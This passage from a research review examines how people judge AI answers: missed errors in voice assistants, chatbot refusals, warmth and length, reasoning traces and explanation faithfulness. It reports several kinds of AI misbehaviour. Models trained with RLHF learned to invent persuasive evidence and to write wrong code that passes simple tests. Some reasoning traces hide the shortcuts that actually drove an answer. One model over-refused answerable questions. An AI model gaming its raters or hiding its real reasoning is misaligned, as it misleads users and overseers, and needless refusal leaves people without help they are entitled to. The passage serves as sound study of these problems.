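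Of 2,552 exchanges, 632, or about a quarter, contained an error. People showed that they noticed about 80% of the breakdowns by complaining or immediately trying to fix them. They may have noticed more, since someone who walks away silently may still know that Alexa failed. Many failures were obvious. When participant P2 asked about Joe Biden's family, Alexa misheard the name and described a family of viruses, and P2 congratulated it on "answering a question I did not ask you".

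Users can recognize an answer so far off topic as wrong without checking it. But the researchers' categories of error covered failures to hear, understand or respond, not answers that were on topic but false. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many false facts people accepted from Alexa.

The share of errors that people notice makes a large difference to how reliable a system seems:

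apparent failure rate = error rate × share of errors noticed

Alexa failed in about 25% of exchanges in these homes, and users noticed about 80% of those failures, so they saw a failure in about one exchange in five. Suppose a chatbot is wrong just as often, but its user notices only one error in ten. The user then sees 2.5 failures in 100 answers, an eighth as many as with Alexa. The chatbot's figures are invented, but they illustrate how a system could seem more reliable only because its errors are harder to see.

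At the start of the third week, Mahmood and colleagues made ChatGPT available through the same speakers, using GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They sent everyone instructions and demonstrated it by phone. Only four of the 15 households used it, mostly on or around the first day. To reach it, people had to open an Alexa "skill", an add-on with its own spoken command. One participant called this "too complicated, too cumbersome" and also found the idea of an artificial conversation repugnant.

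About 31% of the four households' 64 exchanges with ChatGPT failed, compared with about 43% of the questions people asked Alexa in the ordinary way. Most of the ChatGPT failures came from the connection with Alexa, which cut people off or did not detect that they wanted to stop. The comparison is rough because there were few users, they had chosen to try ChatGPT, and the questions differed.

A conversation can go quite differently when the assistant answers every question. In one of this study's exchanges, P15, who took medicine for trouble falling asleep, said that it did not help and asked what would. ChatGPT's suggestions included a bedtime routine and a dark, quiet room. P15 thanked it for "a lot of good information" and asked why the room should be dark, and ChatGPT explained the role of the hormone melatonin. The advice was conventional and probably sound, but P15 had no obvious way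 to check it during the conversation. Mahmood and colleagues recorded whether the exchanges worked but did not assess whether the answers were correct.

### Voice assistants that run on language models

Since that study, companies have put language models behind their voice products, as Amazon has with Alexa+. These assistants can respond to far more requests, and some of their failures are false statements in a confident voice. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three of these products for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, they presented each of 20 false claims about health, politics and world news as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request for a radio script containing the claim.

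ChatGPT's voice mode repeated the falsehood in 22% of the tests and Google's Gemini Live in 23%. For neutral questions, the rate was only 5% for both. When Blachez and colleagues asked for a radio script, it rose to 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini. These figures imply a rate of about 15% for leading questions. Those may matter more to ordinary users than the scripts do, because someone who asks for a script containing a falsehood presumably knows it is false, whereas someone who asks a leading question may already half believe the claim and so be less likely to notice that the answer is wrong.

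Alexa+ declined to repeat any of the false claims. Blachez and colleagues conclude that access to accurate news sources can prevent a voice bot from spreading falsehoods. Their audit measured what the assistants said and included no listeners to judge the answers' credibility.

More recent results for chatbots are better. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the broadcaster and NewsGuard based 30 questions on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". NPR advised more caution with the AI summaries above search results, depending on the product.

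### When a chatbot refuses

Developers can also train a language model to say that it cannot answer when it is unsure. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to such refusals. They had 599 people in the United States rate responses to 18 everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. The researchers prepared true and false answers in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw nine true and nine false answers. The other groups saw two or four refusals, with or without a short reason, and the rest of their 18 responses were half true and half false. The researchers did not tell participants during the test which answers were false.

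People were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. On a five-point scale, true and false answers together averaged 1.94 points above refusals, and true answers averaged 0.75 points above false ones, so false answers scored about a point and a half above refusals.

Nahar and colleagues stress that people preferred false answers to refusals even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate than true ones. But people did not recognise them as false. They rated the accuracy of the false answers at about 3.1 out of 5, in the middle of the scale, and that of the true ones at about 3.9, so they preferred a moderately believable answer to a refusal. This fits the idea that people keep trusting a system when they don't notice its errors. In the voice assistant survey, where people knew that an answer was wrong, they rated the assistant's ability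 about as they did after a non-answer. The two studies are only loosely comparable, however, because the survey measured confidence in a system and Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction with a response.

Such answers can also affect what people believe. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no means of answering. Users accepted the made-up answer in more than half of those cases.

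Nahar and colleagues found that occasional refusals made a system's other answers neither more nor less believable overall, and did not help people tell true answers from false ones. Without refusals, people rated the accuracy of true answers at 3.98 on average and of false ones at 3.06. In the four groups that saw refusals, the averages were between 3.86 and 3.92 for true answers and between 3.05 and 3.16 for false ones. One might have expected refusals to make the other answers more credible, since they suggest that the system answers only when it has good grounds.

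The researchers conclude that users do not automatically take caution as a sign of discernment. In this experiment, participants who drew no conclusion from the refusals were right, because the refusals rotated among the questions regardless of difficulty and half of the remaining answers were false in every group.

If a model refused mostly questions it would get wrong, users would have reason to trust its remaining answers more. Suppose a model would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly if it answered them all, but it refuses 15, of which it would have got 12 wrong. It then gets 77 of the other 85 right, or 91%. An experiment with refusals of this kind, and with feedback on the answers, could test whether people learn to trust the answers more.

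It is difficult to make a model refuse only when it should. In a test that Nahar and colleagues cite, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers on the questions it attempted, but it wrongly refused 57% of the questions that had an answer. Users of such a model would see fewer false answers but miss a lot of correct information.

Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable, but only when they were rare. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, a short explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. People also preferred fuller responses in earlier experiments. According to the review in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Wester and colleagues found that people considered brief denials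 more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. Zheng and colleagues found that people disliked a flat refusal more than a response that gave safe general information and withheld only the harmful details. However, a model that withholds dangerous details may well have the answer, so these reactions may not apply to a model that says it has none.

Although people disliked the individual refusals, they did not rate the system as a whole significantly lower. Nahar and colleagues averaged ratings of qualities such as competence, reliability and usefulness, and the system that never refused scored only 0.09 points higher on the five-point scale than those that did. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. The researchers had measured this need beforehand with statements such as "I don't like situations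 that are uncertain." Across all five groups, people with a strong need for certainty were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated the true answers 0.72 points more accurate than the false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with little need for certainty.

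## Answers that are smoother, longer or more conversational

The people who followed PowerPoint steps that the model had invented found the replies relevant, tidy and easy to read. Because the replies had all three qualities, the study could not show which of them made people believe the answers. To measure the effect of style, researchers have to change one feature of an answer without changing its content, but they rarely manage to change only one.

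### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct. Few could have worked out the multiple-choice answers alone. Participants went along with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

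A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, and users normally never see it. Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with the participants' estimates in two ways. They first sorted the answers into bands by confidence and measured how far the confidence in each band was from the truth:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

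Someone who says "90%" for every answer when 60% are right has an error of 0.3. The second measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is another way to measure discrimination, and guessing would score 0.5.

| With the models' ordinary explanations | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Small GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
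| Calibration error, people | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Right rated above wrong, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Right rated above wrong, people | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but the explanations conveyed little of this to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. The choice of questions may account for some of this, because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the range of the models' confidence evenly, which meant including many hard ones. The small GPT-4o got 85% of a large trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so anyone who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident. But PaLM 2 scored about the same on the full set (51%) as on the selected one (50%), and people's calibration error was largest for that model.

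In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a level of certainty. The researchers varied the stated certainty independently of length.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and more confident with short ones than with none. The explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no difference.

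Steyvers and colleagues take this as a sign of shallow reading, in which people use length as a cue. That may be right, but the longer explanations also gave more reasons, and the bare answers gave none, so people may have responded to the number of reasons rather than the number of words. Separating the two would require adding sentences that give no reasons. In either case, the extra text made people more likely to accept answers without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

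### The same text as a chat or a page

Users also usually read model answers in a chat window, where the text appears as if someone were typing it. To test whether this setting matters, Huschens and colleagues showed 606 people four short encyclopaedia texts, on subjects such as Canada and the Academy Awards, as images of a ChatGPT window, a Wikipedia page or plain text. The setting made no significant difference to how competent or trustworthy people found the texts, and the median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three.

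Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, reached a different conclusion after running two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants watched a recording of ChatGPT typing an answer, watched a video of Alexa speaking it, or read it on a mock Wikipedia page. The wording was the same in all three formats. Half of the answers contained errors, some of which a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. One such error was the advice that people who meet a wolf should make loud noises so that it would not notice them.

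In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when Alexa spoke them than when they read them as an encyclopaedia page. The evidence that ChatGPT has the same disadvantage is weaker, because its difference from the encyclopaedia was significant only in the second experiment (p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.21 in the first). Removing the brand names for half of the participants in the second experiment did not change the results, so the effect does not seem to come from the reputation of ChatGPT or Wikipedia. When asked in general terms, participants rated online encyclopaedias as more trustworthy than either kind of assistant, so one would have expected them to judge the assistants' answers more critically.

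Two features of the study by Huschens and colleagues may explain why one team found an effect and the other didn't. The study used still images, without typing or speech, and Anderl and colleagues point out that earlier work had made the conversation less noticeable. It also used only accurate texts, which a third experiment suggests matters more than the still images.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, also used still images, but included false texts as well as true ones. They showed 405 people in Poland four health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and kept the texts closely matched across formats. One of the two false texts promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medicine.

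| Average credibility, from 1 to 5 | Article | ChatGPT | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True texts | 3.17 | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| False texts | 2.17 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The format did not significantly affect how credible readers found the true texts. They found the false texts more credible as a chat than as an article, and most credible as a forum post. If a conversational format makes readers less watchful, the effect can appear only in texts with errors, and the texts Huschens and colleagues used had none. A company that tested its chat window only with accurate answers would also miss any such effect.

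The forum result counts against the idea that people are especially credulous towards AI, since forum posts come from people. How often participants used language models was also unrelated to how credible they found the ChatGPT texts. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that the conversational format itself may be the cause, or that an article puts people in a more reflective frame of mind, but they had no plain-text version to help decide between these explanations. The formats also differed in that the forum post carried a username hinting at medical expertise and the article had a photograph. There were only two false texts, so an odd reaction to one could have a large influence. People leaned towards disbelieving the false texts in every format, though less strongly in some.

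### A friendlier chatbot

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied the warmth of a chatbot. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with the chatbot's answer, which was right three times and wrong three times. Participants could search the web or ask another AI system before choosing one of four options.

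The researchers had a neutral chatbot generate the answers and a warm one rewrite them in a friendly style. The friendly versions opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Each participant saw either only the friendly versions or only the neutral ones.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer (p = 0.03). Someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral version would agree with the warm one about two times in three. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. The finding supports this, but the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The results therefore fit a general rise in acceptance about as well as a specific effect on wrong answers. Across all answers, warmth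 did not significantly change agreement or accuracy.

People agreed more with wrong answers without becoming significantly less accurate on those questions. This is possible because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Warmth also had no significant effect on whether people consulted other sources, so there is no sign that it worked by discouraging them from checking.

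The friendly versions were warmer and slightly longer, and they flattered the user. Participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.78 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.66 for the friendly one, so a comparison with a curt or impersonal chatbot might have produced a larger effect.

### What is left for fluency

Many writers, including Gulati and Oliver, name fluency as a main reason people believe chatbots. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had evaluators score answers from several unnamed models over three rounds. The evaluators often mixed up separate criteria, such as whether an answer was correct, relevant or well founded. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on how answers looked and judged well-formed wrong answers credible.

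This suggests that people have trouble judging content separately from writing quality, even when the scoring sheet requires it. But Oliveira and colleagues did not vary the writing, and they changed the tasks and the scoring method from round to round, so the role of fluency is their interpretation of what the evaluators did.

A second part of the experiment by Huschens and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of fluency. Half of the texts each person read came from Wikipedia and half from ChatGPT, which had written on the same subjects at about the same length. People read ChatGPT's texts faster and found them clearer and more engaging, but not more competent or trustworthy. This is some evidence against a strong effect of fluency, although the ratings had little room to rise because they were already above 4 out of 5. All of the texts were accurate here too, and texts by different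 writers on a subject such as Canada differ in what they mention as well as in how well they read.

Anderl and colleagues measured fluency by asking people how easy the information was to understand. People found ChatGPT's typed answers and the encyclopaedia page about equally easy, so ease of reading cannot explain why they caught fewer errors in the chat. Relevance cannot explain it either, because each answer responded to the same question in every format. Alexa's answers were the hardest to follow, yet people found them the most credible in the first experiment. People who found the information easier to understand also tended to find it more credible, but both ratings came from questionnaires, and someone who already believes a text may report that it was easy to read.

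The colour-contrast experiments described earlier isolated ease of reading, but only for single sentences and with mixed results. None of the chatbot experiments in this section isolated it. To do so, researchers would need smooth and clumsy versions of the same answer, with the same claims, length and stated confidence. Half of the answers would have to be wrong, or the test might miss an effect for the same reason that Huschens and colleagues may have missed one. Adding typing errors would be the simplest way to make the clumsy version, but readers may take them as a sign of a careless writer. Awkward sentences without mistakes would be a better test of ease of reading.

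### Training that rewards convincing answers

Style matters more if developers unintentionally train models to use whatever convinces people. Developers train most chat models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher. If raters prefer long explanations or are misled by confident ones, the chat model learns to produce them.

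Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one reason why explanations sound surer than the models' own probabilities warrant. They also suggest that because a model writes each piece of text to fit what came before, an explanation that follows an answer will tend to support it. They did not test either idea.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the output of two models before and after further training. One was a small model that answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. For the question-answering task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, saw the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Both groups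 earned more for correct decisions.

The researchers rewarded the passage model using a predictor of human judgments. One version was trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on user votes from ChatbotArena, a public site for comparing chatbots. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a predictor. The researchers had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

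| Before and after training | Passages, ratings of arguments | Passages, ChatbotArena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were correct barely more often than before. In the first column, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

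For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and mistaken judgments by 14.4. If the share of correct programs had stayed exactly the same, these figures would mean that practically all of the added approval went to wrong programs, because approving another wrong program adds a mistake and approving another correct program removes one.

Wen and colleagues found that the passage model made up evidence both before and after training, but that the evidence was more persuasive afterwards. In one case the model quoted invented figures for what free access to research would add to national economies, and the evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, some had begun by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed that they were flawed.

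The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts. Evaluators who could not follow a program relied on their own tests, which the trained model's wrong programs tended to pass. Smooth writing is therefore not always what convinces people. That depends on how they check an answer, and training can produce wrong answers that pass whatever checks they use.

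The problem seems to have come from what the training rewarded, not from the training itself. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Developers can do this for problems where a program can check the answer. For the questions this report covers, the rater, like the user, often cannot check the answer in the time available, so a reward based on the rater's opinion has the same weakness.

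The models in these tests were far smaller than the ones in today's chat products, the researchers trained them on narrow tasks, and the evaluators had limited time. The percentages therefore should not be applied to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. But the mechanism can work in a model of any size, because it requires only that raters accept some wrong answers and that the model can learn which ones.

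### When good writing is a fair sign

Readers are arguably right to treat good writing as a sign of quality. Someone who explains a tax rule clearly has usually understood it. Contradictions suggest that the writer probably hasn't understood the subject, so the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study who rejected inconsistent arguments were right to do so.

How much a style should count depends on how much more often it comes with right answers than with wrong ones:

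odds of being right, given the style = odds before × P(style | right) / P(style | wrong)

In an invented example, a model is right 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one. If 90% of its right answers read well but only 45% of its wrong ones do, the odds that a well-written answer is right are eight to one, or about 89%, so a reader is right to trust it more. If further training makes 95% of both kinds read well, the odds drop back to four to one and fluency adds nothing, as in the case described earlier. Wen and colleagues saw consistency lose its value as a sign of correctness in the same way. If the training also makes wrong answers more persuasive than right ones, an especially persuasive answer should lower the reader's confidence.

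Good writing stops being a fair sign that an answer is right when the writer can produce it without understanding the subject, or has learned to produce it because readers reward it. Both are true of language models to some degree. The ordinary explanations that Steyvers and colleagues showed people may still have carried a little information about which answers were right, since people rated right answers above wrong ones slightly more often than chance, though some of that success may have come from what they already knew.

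The clarity that makes an answer pleasant to read can also help readers find its mistakes, if they are able to recognise them. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programs the model wrote before training had clearly separated parts, and evaluators could find the part that was wrong. Clarity is less help to a parent asking whether a child can take two medicines together, because each sentence of the answer can be clear and still be something only a pharmacist could judge.

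## Answers shown with and without the model's steps

A parent who cannot judge a model's answer about two medicines might hope to learn more by seeing how the model reached it. Many current models write intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of this text. A model can also write a *post-hoc explanation*, a justification produced after the answer, which can look much like a reasoning trace on the screen.

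*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an older study of AI advice, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. A model's reasoning trace could have the same effect, but traces often contain false starts and doubts, which might make readers more cautious than a tidy explanation would.

### An exam that most people could not solve

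In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had enough background to follow an explanation but mostly could not solve problems at this level. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning trace researchers can read. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

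Participants were in five groups of about 25. One group saw only the answer, one also saw the full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. For the other two groups, the researchers gave the question and R1's answer to a different model, DeepSeek V3, and asked it to write arguments. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | "False trust" |
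|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

People told right answers from wrong ones just as well with the trace as with the two-sided explanation, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved this ability. They also write that traces raise acceptance regardless of correctness, but the trace raised acceptance only of right answers. People accepted wrong answers about as often with it as without it. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both.

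People accepted 64.5% of answers when shown the trace and 57.3% when shown arguments on both sides. They accepted the same share with no explanation as with the two-sided one, but more of the answers they accepted with the two-sided explanation were right. A developer who wants to avoid persuading people of false claims has some reason to prefer the two-sided version.

The last column of the table gives false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is the measure Palod and colleagues emphasise. Someone who accepted every answer in this experiment, or decided by tossing a coin, would have a false trust of 50%. The measure ignores right answers that people reject, so someone who accepted only one answer, which happened to be right, would score zero, the best possible score. It also depends on how often the model is right. If 95 of 100 answers were right and people judged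 them as they did here, false trust would be about 3.7% with the trace and 3.5% with the two-sided explanation. Per hundred answers, readers of the two-sided explanation would accept 0.4 fewer wrong ones than readers of the trace, but reject about seven more right ones.

The groups were also too small to compare precisely. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers, so a group of 25 made about 100 judgments of each kind. Treating these judgments as independent gives each discrimination figure a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. The trace group's advantage over the group that saw only answers, 14.8 points, has a margin of about 19, so the true advantage could be zero. Even combined, the four groups that saw some kind of explanation did not clearly do better than the group that saw none. Researchers would need about 80 people per group for a good chance of confirming a difference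 of 15 points, and no realistic number would be enough to confirm a difference of 0.2 points.

The choice of questions adds further uncertainty. Everyone saw the same four problems and four others drawn at random. The shared problems make the groups easier to compare, but one unusually convincing explanation among them could noticeably shift a group's result.

#### People who could not solve the problem

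Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the answer correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
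| Arguments for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

The last column is closest to the situation of a user who cannot check an answer. With the answer alone, these people did slightly worse than chance, and arguments for the answer brought them to about chance. Palod and colleagues recommend the two-sided explanation for people who are unsure of themselves. Among those who could not solve the problem, however, the trace led to slightly more correct judgments and slightly less false trust (43.9%, compared with 45.9%). The groups are too small for a difference of about two points to justify preferring the trace, but the result does not favour the two-sided explanation either.

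People who knew the solution hardly needed help. Some of them seem to have done worse with the trace or with arguments on both sides, perhaps because a good objection can make someone doubt a correct judgment. But few participants knew the solutions, and some of the percentages for this group may be based on as few as 13 judgments.

#### Traces that people found unhelpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the traces. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations after seeing only the question and the finished answer, with no access to the process that produced the answer.

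The published percentages make it possible to work out how many answers people accepted in each case:

| Did the text help? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, yes | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 4 |
| Trace, no | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 30 |
| For and against, yes | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 | 27 |
| For and against, no | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 | 2 |

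When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and could barely tell right ones from wrong ones. Almost all of the trace's advantage came from cases in which they found it unhelpful. One plausible reason is that a model tends to write a confusing trace when a question is hard for it, and readers took the confusion as a sign that the answer might be wrong. If so, a company that tidied its traces until everyone found them helpful might remove the confusion that made them informative.

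The two-sided explanations show the opposite pattern, in that people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones almost only when they said the text had helped. Palod and colleagues' argument is stronger here than in their overall comparison, because a feeling of understanding went with better judgment when people had seen both sides but not when they had read a trace. However, participants answered the helpfulness question after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

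In the exam results, people accepted 58.0% of wrong answers after one-sided arguments and 46.9% after two-sided ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which reasons to doubt an AI's prediction also reduced overreliance, compared with the usual reasons to believe it. It is not obvious why arguments against an answer should help, since DeepSeek V3 had to produce some even when the answer was right. In the researchers' example, the arguments against a correct answer to an integral were a list of possible slips, such as forgetting to halve a result, that could be raised about almost any calculation. Such objections may still prompt readers to look for a slip, and may happen to identify it when there is one.

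### Hiring with a fact that the AI lacked

The participants in the exam experiment knew less than the model, but users often know something relevant that the model does not, such as what medicine a child has already taken that day. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this situation with 752 people who acted as hiring managers.

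Each applicant had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave the most weight to personality fit determined whether the applicant should be hired, and participants could learn the pattern from ten past decisions. For the first 20 applicants, both the participants and the AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. Participants first decided on each applicant without the AI's help, then saw its recommendation and decided again. They earned money for correct decisions but did not learn which ones were correct.

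One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Another saw one paragraph of reasoning, and another saw three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra fact (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

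People relied on the AI less when they had a fact the AI lacked, but those who saw its reasoning adjusted less. Over 20 applicants, the extra fact led to about 3.6 more correct decisions without reasoning and 3.0 more with extensive reasoning. The difference of about half a decision is small but statistically significant (p = 0.002). Three paragraphs of reasoning persuaded people hardly more than one, unlike the longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested.

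Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning makes people rely less on what they know. The agreement rates fit this well, because some people deferred to the AI more readily when they saw its reasoning, even though they had already made their own decision and knew exactly which fact it lacked. The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because they measure improvement from the first 20 applicants to the next 20. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first part, when the AI's judgments were better than theirs. A group that starts with higher accuracy has less to gain, so part of the difference in gains may come from that higher starting point rather than from lower accuracy in the second part.

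The researchers also had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning before showing it to participants. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons "that support the final decision", written as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". The rewriting made the texts readable and comparable, but it removed the hesitation that may have helped readers in the exam experiment. The hiring results are therefore better evidence about one-sided arguments written like a train of thought than about raw traces. Since products show edited versions of their models' traces, the results may still apply to what users see, depending on how much doubt the editing leaves in.

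Such editing can hide relevant evidence. In one of the texts, the argument against an applicant with the lowest education rating and middling experience is that the company had once rejected someone with equal experience and far better education. This was true, but the text leaves out two other applicants among the ten past decisions whose education and experience ratings were identical to each other's. The company hired one and rejected the other, a clear sign that something else mattered.

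### Errors planted in the steps

Readers are particularly bad at noticing what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one explanation each. Each explanation used a picture and a short description of a social situation to reach a step-by-step verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether they saw a factual or logical error.

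About 69% of people reported an error when an explanation contained a contradiction and 66% when it contained an invented detail, but only 39% when it left out a step. About 16% reported an error in a sound explanation. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should have been there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. They also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in explanations from six real models.

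People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who had read a sound explanation (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. This supports the suggestion from the voice assistant studies that people more often miss a fluent system's errors than forgive them.

Half of the explanations led to the verdict that the benchmark's annotators had agreed on, and half led to the opposite one. The researchers broke down the results by verdict, so readers can distinguish general suspicion from the ability to find errors.

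| Explanation | Reported an error, expected verdict | Reported an error, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Readers reported far more errors when the verdict was one most people would reject. They also reported far more errors in sound explanations with such verdicts, and subtracting these false alarms removes most of the difference. For contradictions, this leaves 51 points with the expected verdict and 55 with the opposite one, and for missing steps it leaves 27 and 21. Disliking the conclusion made people more suspicious without clearly making them better at finding flaws. Some of the false alarms were arguably reasonable, since a person who is sure a verdict is wrong can infer that the reasoning went wrong somewhere.

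Users who cannot check an answer usually do not sense when its conclusion is wrong. A wrong dose of medicine, for example, does not feel wrong the way a wrong verdict on cruelty does, so these users may be as unsuspicious as the people in the first column.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". People reported errors in 50.4% of cautious explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their trust stayed about the same. The researchers say that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these rates appear to include the sound explanations, since the average for the flawed ones alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms, so the averages do not establish that a confident tone made people worse at recognising errors.

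### Steps the model may not have used

Even a reader who could follow every step might not learn how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the question affects the steps and the steps determine the answer, and as unfaithful if the question affects the answer through a shortcut that bypasses the steps. To find such shortcuts, researchers often add a hint to the prompt, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B." If the model then changes its answer to B and its steps don't mention the expert, the steps have left out something that affected the answer.

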